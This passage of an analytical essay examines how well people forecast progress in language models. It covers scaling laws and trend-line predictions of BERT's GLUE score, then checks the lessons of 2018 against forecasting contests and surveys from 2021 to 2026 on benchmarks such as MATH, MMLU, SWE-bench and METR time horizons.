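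| 100 million | 2.96 | 19 |
| 1 billion | 2.54 | 13 |

Each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by 14%. Starting from 1 million words, the first 14% reduction takes 9 million more words, and the third takes 900 million more. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. Halving the error rate on photographs, where the exponent $b$ was 0.309, takes only about nine times as many pictures.

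Someone who read this paper in early 2018 could have found it either encouraging or discouraging. Progress in word prediction was very regular and did not level off in this range. But it was also slow, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to become significantly more accurate. That would be a serious obstacle if people had to label the data, but word prediction needs no labels.

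Hestness and colleagues also found that changing the network's design moved the whole curve up or down but barely changed its steepness. A forecaster could therefore project the gains from training an existing design on more text, but not the one-off gain from a better design, which they described as depending on "unreliable epiphany".

BERT was trained on about four times as much text as GPT, 3.3 billion words against 800 million. Taken at face value, the power law gives a loss about 9% lower. This can't be turned into a forecast of BERT's GLUE score, because nobody had published how many GLUE points a given drop in loss would add. Hestness and colleagues had tested their language models only on predicting more text of the same kind. OpenAI had remarked in June that lower loss and better task performance went together, but gave no figures.

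The regularity had appeared in earlier work. Hestness and colleagues found what looked like a power law in a 2001 study by Banko and Brill, who trained programs to choose between easily confused words. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several more examples from 2015 to 2018, and considers network size and the amount of data together. According to *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), OpenAI then found very similar results for language models at a much larger scale, though BERT had been out for some time by then.

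### A line through two GLUE scores

A forecaster without a theory could simply have extended the scores. The GLUE paper appeared on 20 April 2018 and OpenAI announced GPT on 11 June, 52 days later. The best score rose from 68.9 to 72.8 in that time, or 0.075 points a day. BERT came out on 11 October, another 122 days later, and the line gives

$$72.8 + 122 \times \frac{72.8 - 68.9}{52} \approx 82.0.$$

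BERT scored 80.5, which was 1.5 points away from the prediction. This does not necessarily mean that BERT was on trend, although the error looks impressively small for such a crude method.

But a straight line is only one of several reasonable assumptions. Systems might instead remove a constant share of the remaining errors in each period, so that progress slows as scores approach 100. Or the odds of a right answer, $s/(100-s)$ for a score of $s$, might grow by a constant factor each period. (This treats the GLUE average as a percentage of right answers, which isn't quite true.) The table applies each assumption to the same two scores.

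| What stays constant over time | Forecast for 11 October 2018 | Forecast date for reaching 87.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 82.0 | December 2018 |
| Growth factor of the odds | 80.7 | February 2019 |
| Share of the gap to 100 closed | 80.1 | March 2019 |
| Share of the gap to 87.1 closed | 79.0 | Never |
| Actual result | 80.5 | June 2019 |

Every version predicts the October score well. Their predicted dates for reaching the human baseline of 87.1 differ, and all are wrong. The straight line reaches the baseline about half a year too early, and it reaches a perfect score of 100 in June 2019, when the best real system had 87.6.

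The straight line's success in October also owes a good deal to luck. The first score came from the designers' own test system and the second from a different team, so the slope partly reflects how strong a starting system the designers happened to build. If we start from 70.0, the figure in their revised paper, the line gives 79.4 for October. The line would also have been about three points too low if Google had released the same system in mid-August, and about six points too high in mid-December. By February 2019, when Microsoft scored 82.7, the line had reached 92.

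A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate how far the next point might fall from the line. A forecaster who wanted a range would have had to estimate it from the history of other benchmarks. In June, that forecaster might have predicted a score of around 80 by October, while noting that anything from 73 to 85 wouldn't be surprising. This would still have been useful because it treats a jump of seven or eight points as an ordinary possibility.

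Plotting scores against computation seems more principled than plotting them against dates, but here it does worse. On the eight tasks other than WNLI, Devlin and colleagues report averages of 71.0 for a system using ELMo and 75.1 for GPT. GPT used about 12 times as much computation as ELMo, so each tenfold increase went with 3.8 points. For the larger BERT, this gives

$$75.1 + 3.8 \times \log_{10}\frac{1.9\times 10^{20}}{4.0\times 10^{19}} \approx 77.7.$$

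BERT's actual GLUE average was 82.1. Even someone who knew Google's budget in advance would have predicted a score more than four points too low. The slope from ELMo to GPT is also unreliable, because the two models differed in much more than computation.

### Causes of the gains

The shortfall suggests that much of BERT's lead came from a better method rather than a bigger budget or, in the terms of Hestness and colleagues, that BERT moved to a lower error curve. An experiment by Devlin and colleagues supports this. On the first version of SQuAD, a BERT that reads only from left to right scores 77.8 instead of 88.5.

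GPT's developers had run comparable tests in June. They trained the same transformer on the GLUE tasks without pretraining, and separately replaced the transformer with a pretrained LSTM.

| Version of GPT | Average over eight tasks | Grammaticality (CoLA) | Sentence similarity (STS-B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 |
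| No pretraining | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 |

Removing pretraining from GPT lowers its score by 14.8 points, and replacing its transformer with an LSTM lowers it by 5.6. Pretraining was evidently the more important ingredient, though both figures are somewhat inflated. The LSTM had only one layer, while the transformer had twelve, and nobody would have chosen to train such a large transformer from scratch on a few thousand sentences. The realistic alternative in June 2018 was the best specialised system for each task, and GPT was barely ahead of those.

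RoBERTa, a version of BERT retrained in 2019, is the best evidence of how much more performance Google could have gotten from BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and its task of predicting hidden words, but changed how they trained the model. The SQuAD scores in this table are from a newer version of the test, in which some questions have no answer.

| Training | Text | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
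|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 13 GB | 86.6 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 89.0 | 87.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| 300,000 steps | 160 GB | 90.0 | 88.7 |
| 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 90.2 | 89.4 |

In this paper's table, two-thirds of the improvement on MNLI came in the first step, on essentially the same text (the difference between 13 and 16 gigabytes probably reflects different cleaning). Ten times more text added 0.3 points, and training five times longer added another 0.9. Summaries of the paper often credit the gains to longer training on more data, which the table only partly supports.

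However, most of the first step probably came from more training rather than a cleverer recipe. RoBERTa used far larger batches, so in 100,000 steps it processed about three times as many passages as BERT had in a million, all of them at full length. By *ELECTRA*'s counts, this took 3.4 times as much computation. Liu and colleagues, who concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained", gained little when they tested individual changes on the smaller BERT with computation held roughly constant. Larger batches improved MNLI accuracy by at most half a point, and dropping the sentence-order exercise improved it by 0.7 points.

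The effects of more text and longer training are also hard to separate. In 100,000 steps, a model with ten times the text processes the same number of words, but with more variety and less repetition. The benefit of the extra text might show only in the later rows, where a model limited to 16 gigabytes would have been trained on the same books many more times. Liu and colleagues didn't run the longer training on 16 gigabytes for comparison.

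*On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) cites a result that counts against equating progress with bigger networks. A RoBERTa about a third the size of the larger BERT, trained on a larger collection of text, did slightly better on GLUE.

BERT's undertraining made the next improvement easier to predict, because the fix was obvious and mostly required money. After October 2018, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that somebody would train BERT for longer and gain several points. This supports Dean's description of BERT as a small first step.

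Other gains came from ideas that no trend in computation would have revealed. BERT learns only from the 15% of words that its developers hid. In *ELECTRA*, a small network replaces some of the words with plausible alternatives, and the main network decides whether each word in the passage is original. A model of the same size as the smaller BERT, trained with the same computation, averaged 85.1 on GLUE, compared with BERT's 82.2. (These averages leave out WNLI and use different questions from the leaderboard's.) When the researchers let the main network learn from only 15% of the words, the gain almost disappeared.

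The same method let a model with 14 million parameters score 79.0, compared with 78.8 for GPT on the same questions. The smaller model came 21 months after GPT and trained for two days on one chip, using less than a fiftieth of GPT's computation. The comparison slightly overstates the gain from later methods, because OpenAI had tuned GPT very lightly. Still, a forecaster who watched only computation would have missed a 50-fold improvement in efficiency.

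Improvements also came from many small changes. *Cramming* (2022) describes an attempt to train a BERT-like model in one day on a single graphics chip, using what researchers had learned since 2018. It attributes about two GLUE points to changes in architecture, one to better data and half a point to the training procedure.

### Three years between the proposal and the result

Dai and Le proposed pretraining in November 2015, but their proposal had little effect until 2018, which is odd if pretraining mattered so much. The natural explanation is a shortage of computing power, and Devlin gave it when he credited modern hardware for BERT's success. OpenAI's study provides a way to check this explanation.

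In 2014, Google trained a translation system on eight chips for ten days. Each chip could do 3.5 trillion operations per second, compared with 12 trillion for the chips OpenAI used to train GPT. At the same efficiency, and leaving memory aside, eight of the older chips would have needed about 103 days to train GPT, and 27 would have needed a month. According to OpenAI, large experiments in 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips. Training something like GPT in 2015 would therefore have been expensive but possible.

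The transformer did not exist in 2015; it appeared in June 2017. The LSTM version of GPT gives some idea of what pretraining could have done without it. Its average score of 69.1 is well below GPT's, and also below the 71.0 of the system that used ELMo. A team that used a month of computing to pretrain an LSTM in 2015 might have got a respectable result, but few people would have called it a breakthrough. A better LSTM might have done more, as ULMFiT later showed on text classification.

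Howard and Ruder's explanation, that people didn't know how to fine-tune, also fits. The lack of a shared benchmark before GLUE does too, since a method whose main strength is working on many tasks looks unremarkable when each group reports only one or two. The evidence is not enough to determine how much each reason contributed, but together they make the date of the jump look rather accidental. A forecaster in 2016 could have had good grounds to expect that pretraining would eventually work, but no way to tell whether it would take one year or five.

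### From word prediction to task scores

People who study scaling often contrast the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, with scores on particular tasks, which can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. If the contrast is real, even someone who could forecast the loss perfectly could predict little about what a model will be able to do.

One reply is that scoring rules create many of the sudden jumps. Suppose a task requires a ten-word answer with every word right, and a model gets each word right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The model gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. As $q$ rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. With partial credit for each word, the same improvement would look gradual. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer, but a forecaster who can measure $q$ could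 predict it.

GLUE should be less prone to such jumps, since each answer is a single label or rating and the final score averages thousands of them. Devlin and colleagues provide data to test this in their experiment on network size, where they report each network's perplexity at filling in hidden words and its accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Layers | Perplexity | MNLI | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
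| 3 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 6 (simpler version) | 5.24 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
| 6 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 | 91.3 |
| 12 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| 12 (wider) | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| 24 (wider) | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 93.7 |

Better word prediction goes with better accuracy in every row and on every task. We can test whether this relationship also allows a forecast by fitting a straight line between loss and accuracy for the first four networks, the largest of which is the size of GPT, and extending it to the biggest network. The line gives 88.0 on MNLI, 91.0 on MRPC and 95.4 on SST-2, while the actual scores were 86.6, 87.8 and 93.7. The forecasts are 1.4 to 3.2 points too high, presumably because gains shrink as accuracy nears its ceiling, but they would still have given a forecaster a rough idea of the gains from tripling the parameters.

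The small model in *ELECTRA* shows the same pattern with training time. Its GLUE average was 74.1 after a sixteenth of its training. The next four doublings of training time added 1.9, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 points. Within one method, then, average scores on these tasks followed a very regular trend.

The relation between loss and accuracy doesn't hold across training methods. GPT had a perplexity of 18.4 on its corpus of books, while the smaller version of BERT, which is the same size as GPT, had a perplexity of 3.99 on hidden words. These numbers aren't comparable, because BERT reads in both directions. ELECTRA's main network doesn't predict words, so it has no perplexity. A forecaster who had worked out the relation for GPT would have had to start again for BERT in October 2018 and for ELECTRA in 2020.

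Scores on single tasks are harder to predict than the average score. The smaller BERT improved on GPT by an average of 4.5 points over the eight tasks, but by only 0.9 on the Quora questions and by 10.4 on RTE. GPT's results gave no indication that RTE would improve most.

The table of network sizes would have been the most useful forecasting tool of 2018, because it shows how benchmark scores rise as word prediction improves. But it came too late to forecast the score it could have helped to predict, because both were published in the same paper in October.

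## Forecasting contests since 2021 as a test of the lesson

The simplest lesson of 2018 is that people underestimate progress in language technology. If forecasters had learned this, their predictions after BERT and GPT-3 should have been about right. If the lesson is a reliable rule, the predictions that still missed should mostly have been too low. Since 2021, several contests and surveys have produced enough dated, numerical forecasts to test both expectations.

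### Two hard tests on Hypermind

In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants gave probability distributions for the best scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were recent tests for language models, and Steinhardt's student Dan Hendrycks had led the work on both.

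*Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023) describes two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. GPT-3 had scored 44% on it, where guessing gives about 25% and an expert in each subject would get 89.8%. MATH has high-school competition problems. The best model solved about 7% of them, while computer science students solved between 40% and 90%. MATH's designers had noticed that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and expected substantial progress to require better algorithms as well as scaling.

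| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Recognising photographs altered to fool the network | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The MATH result was four times the forecast. Participants had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly optimistic.

On both MMLU and MATH, the result fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% chance. If such ranges are accurate and the four questions are independent, the chance of two or more misses is

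$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.05.$$

The true chance is somewhat higher, because one advance in language models can raise both scores. Four questions are too few to prove that forecasters were biased, but the size of the miss on MATH is hard to explain as bad luck.

That miss depended on an accident of timing, though. One system, Minerva, raised the published record from about 7% to 50%, and its paper appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. If it had come out two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite the contest as evidence of overoptimism, even though Minerva would have been just as good at mathematics.

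The contest's design may also have contributed to the miss. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety Forecasting, a group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score on MATH without those limits. The score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. A few careless participants don't explain the miss either, since *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* describes missing badly on two of the questions and still finishing 70th out of 146.

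### What NLP researchers thought of scaling in 2022

Hypermind's forecasters were mostly generalists. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in May and June of that year, just before Minerva appeared. It analysed answers from 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of the others would agree.

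One statement was that scaling up existing methods with the computation and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but respondents had guessed that 47% would, the largest such gap in the survey. About half thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

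These answers show doubt about scaling, but they are difficult to score as forecasts. Someone could reject such a sweeping statement and still expect rapid progress the following year, and 57% did regard recent large models as significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half, though Michael and colleagues note that some may have meant that NLP would merge with the rest of AI. Sixty-one percent agreed with a more checkable statement, that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

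The sample leans towards people at universities (73% of respondents), people in the United States and Twitter users. If Bowman is right that the people scaling up models in industry had little contact with academic NLP, the survey probably missed many of the strongest believers in scaling.

The 30-point gap is also a reason to be careful with recollections of 2018, such as Bowman's account of what the field had assumed. Researchers in 2022 badly misjudged what their colleagues believed at the time, so there is reason for some doubt about even a confident memory of what the field believed four or five years earlier.

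In mid-2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts repeated her 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which asked about specific abilities, and this time their forecasts were less accurate. According to Cotra, they expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. These forecasts, made four years after BERT, look too cautious even allowing for the dispute over how good ChatGPT's essays were.

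### Better forecasts, with an hour's preparation

After the first Hypermind results, Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) describes how his research group prepared by spending an hour listing considerations and looking up relevant facts. He then published probability distributions over the MATH and MMLU scores he expected for June 2023.

One way to judge such a forecast is by the percentile of the result. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to a score of $x$ or lower, and $x^*$ is the actual score, then

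$$u = F(x^*).$$

A value of $u$ near 1 means progress was much faster than expected, and a value near 0 means it was much slower. Over many questions, a good forecaster's values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and GPT-4's MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much on MATH and too little on MMLU. He also found that he had correctly expected most of the MMLU gain to come from better general-purpose models. For MATH, he had listed most of the right sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. Two questions are very few, but the results and reasoning together suggest some skill. The Metaculus community's forecasts on the same date were similar and, in his judgement, slightly better.

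Hypermind's participants had a month longer and did worse. In August 2022 their distribution for MMLU was again far too low, even though the same test had already surprised them in the past year. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that their median at the time, 72.5%, was below the 74.2% that combining the strengths of two existing systems would give. SWAG's first published scores were misleading in a similar way in 2018 because they left out GPT. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by checking what existing methods would score, without having to foresee an invention.

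Some people also knew results before the public did. A participant commented under Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before its release. BERT's team at Google must also have known its results for some weeks or months before October 2018. Progress looks more sudden to outsiders partly because of the delay between a result and its publication.

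A larger contest ran at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants, who made their forecasts between June and October 2022. They included subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on earlier questions. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated language models' scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, and that superforecasters underestimated them more.

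In an example from Steinhardt's post, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance in the first stage that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, only about five points above Minerva's score that same summer. Many of them had apparently not heard of Minerva. The AI experts' median was about 80% by the final stage, and Steinhardt suspects they may have done better simply because they learned of Minerva in time.

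### Sixty-nine questions from one tournament

MATH and MMLU became well known partly because the forecasts about them failed. Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers a broader sample, the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. Prieto calculated the percentile of each result, as in the formula above, and found no overall bias. The percentiles were spread about as evenly as one would expect from good forecasters.

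But when he separated the questions by subject, he found that benchmark scores had risen faster than people had forecast. Computing hardware had improved more slowly than forecast, researchers had posted fewer papers, and economic measures such as technology companies' stock market values were slightly lower than forecast. Someone who had learned from 2018 to raise every forecast about AI would have done better on the benchmark questions and worse on most of the others.

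Prieto doubts that all of these questions are informative about AI. Some concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. Forecasters also found the questions difficult. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets a log score of zero. The average score on these questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across Metaculus, and about three in ten forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts about two years ahead were at least as accurate as those less than a year ahead.

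Results varied even among the benchmark questions. The nearly exact forecast for SuperGLUE in June 2021 came from this tournament. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2021) asked about the reading test SQuAD 2.0. When the question closed in April 2021, 30 people expected the best system to match the official answers exactly on 92% of questions by February 2023. The result was 90.9%. Minerva and ChatGPT both came out during those 22 months, so the record on an old test can barely change while the technology improves greatly. Researchers presumably had little reason to work on the last few points.

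### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people interested in AI forecasting had seen several surprises of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted developments in 2025. The organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the respondents already believed in rapid progress.

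| Benchmark | What the system does | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

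The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model where available. The model had just raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

These forecasts were far better than those of 2021. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it put the result at 66.3%, but it later corrected the result to 72.6%, more than 12 points above the forecast. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

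On SWE-bench Verified, participants argued that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise, and that companies were working hard on this test. Both reasons were sensible, but the highest achievable score was probably lower than they thought. OpenAI's audit, released in February 2026, found faulty test cases in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

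Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast slightly lower benchmark scores but were no less accurate than the rest. Belief in rapid long-term progress therefore doesn't explain why the group did well. Knowing the latest scores may have helped more.

Effects outside the laboratory were harder to predict. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion. The survey had given participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Participants expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have produced about $22 billion from the correct figure. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

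But the forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%.

Three other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Participants gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to mean much. Many participants had doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise.

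People who expected fast progress could also overestimate it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes how automated AI research might rapidly increase AI abilities. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been slower than predicted.

### Forecasts for 2026

The following year's forecasts have again tended to be too low so far. At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming competitions. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out, the best model without external tools had solved none of the hard problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*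 (2026) concludes that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The conclusion is probably right, but it depends on very little data, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. The experts had predicted about two right answers on the set of 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Before that, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The institute will also count the best score on any set of problems, so a lucky or easy set is more likely to decide the outcome.

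The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon became outdated almost as quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecast comes from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this nearly matched both medians with more than seven months of the year left.

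People who follow AI closely made the same mistake. Cotra finished third among 421 participants in the 2025 survey. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her January forecast of METR's time horizon at 50% success already looked clearly too low by early March. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher who had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 says he now expects it to be much faster.

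AI systems also compete at forecasting, and people have predicted how soon they would match the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In a February 2026 report, the median superforecaster thought AI would win on the institute's own benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's published summary gives a very different impression from the full report.

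That July, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI had caught up, and on 5 September an AI system won Metaculus' seasonal contest for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, though the margin was far too small to be statistically significant. Silver's estimate now looks much too slow, and 2028 looks rather late.

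### Old tests, new tests and effects outside the laboratory

The direction of the errors depends a good deal on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score near the ceiling | SuperGLUE, June 2021 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| | SQuAD 2.0, February 2023 | 92 | 90.9 |
| | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88 | 80.9 |
| Hard test with much headroom | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
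| | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62 | 82 |
| | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40 | 40.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14 | At least 33 |
| Effect outside the laboratory | Three AI companies' revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| | Americans most worried about technology, 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |

All three forecasts of scores near a ceiling were too high, and all five on hard tests were too low, although the error on FrontierMath was tiny. Of the two real-world forecasts, one was too high and the other too low.

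Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A record score can't fall or exceed 100%. When the MATH record was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Near 100%, forecasts have more room to be too high than too low. These limits explain the size of the misses better than their direction, because a well-judged median should still be too high about half the time. For a test with a low record, a forecaster can keep a modest median and still give a substantial chance to a much higher score. Hypermind's participants erred mainly by giving much higher scores too little chance.

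The 2018 jump resembles the results on the hard tests. GLUE and SWAG were both new and left plenty of room for improvement, and the GLUE paper expressed doubts about existing methods, much as the MATH paper did about scaling. In 2018, as in 2022, researchers had already published useful methods but had not yet fully applied them to the tests.

Before BERT, the record on GLUE was already in the middle of the scale and had just risen with GPT, so even a crude trend line would have come close to BERT's score. FrontierMath was in a similar position at the start of 2025, when o3 had just shown that a new kind of model worked on it. Forecasters who took that into account were almost exactly right. On MATH in 2021, by contrast, no published result had shown that fast progress was possible. One success doesn't establish a rule, but it suggests that people forecast best just after the first sign that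 a new method works well. In language, that moment came between January and June 2018.

### The missing failures

Even the pattern on hard tests may be exaggerated. Researchers build new benchmarks around tasks that current models do badly, and contest organisers choose the benchmarks that seem most important. Both choices favour tests with room for large improvement. People are also more likely to write about a forecast that was far off than about one that was two points off. This last objection applies less to Steinhardt's contest, because he chose all four questions beforehand and reported every result. On his two vision tests, one forecast was slightly too low and the other too high.

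The phrase "ImageNet moment" has the same problem. People remember Ruder's essay because pretrained language models did take over, but one success doesn't show how often such announcements come true. To find out, someone would have to collect every dated claim that robotics, biology or another field was having its ImageNet moment, including the forgotten ones, and check what happened in the following years.

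Forecasting questions set in advance for several fields are the nearest substitute, and their results give little reason to expect other fields to advance as fast as language processing did. AI systems met the 2016 survey's question-answering milestones before any of its robotics milestones, and vision researchers were slow to give up ImageNet even after CLIP appeared.
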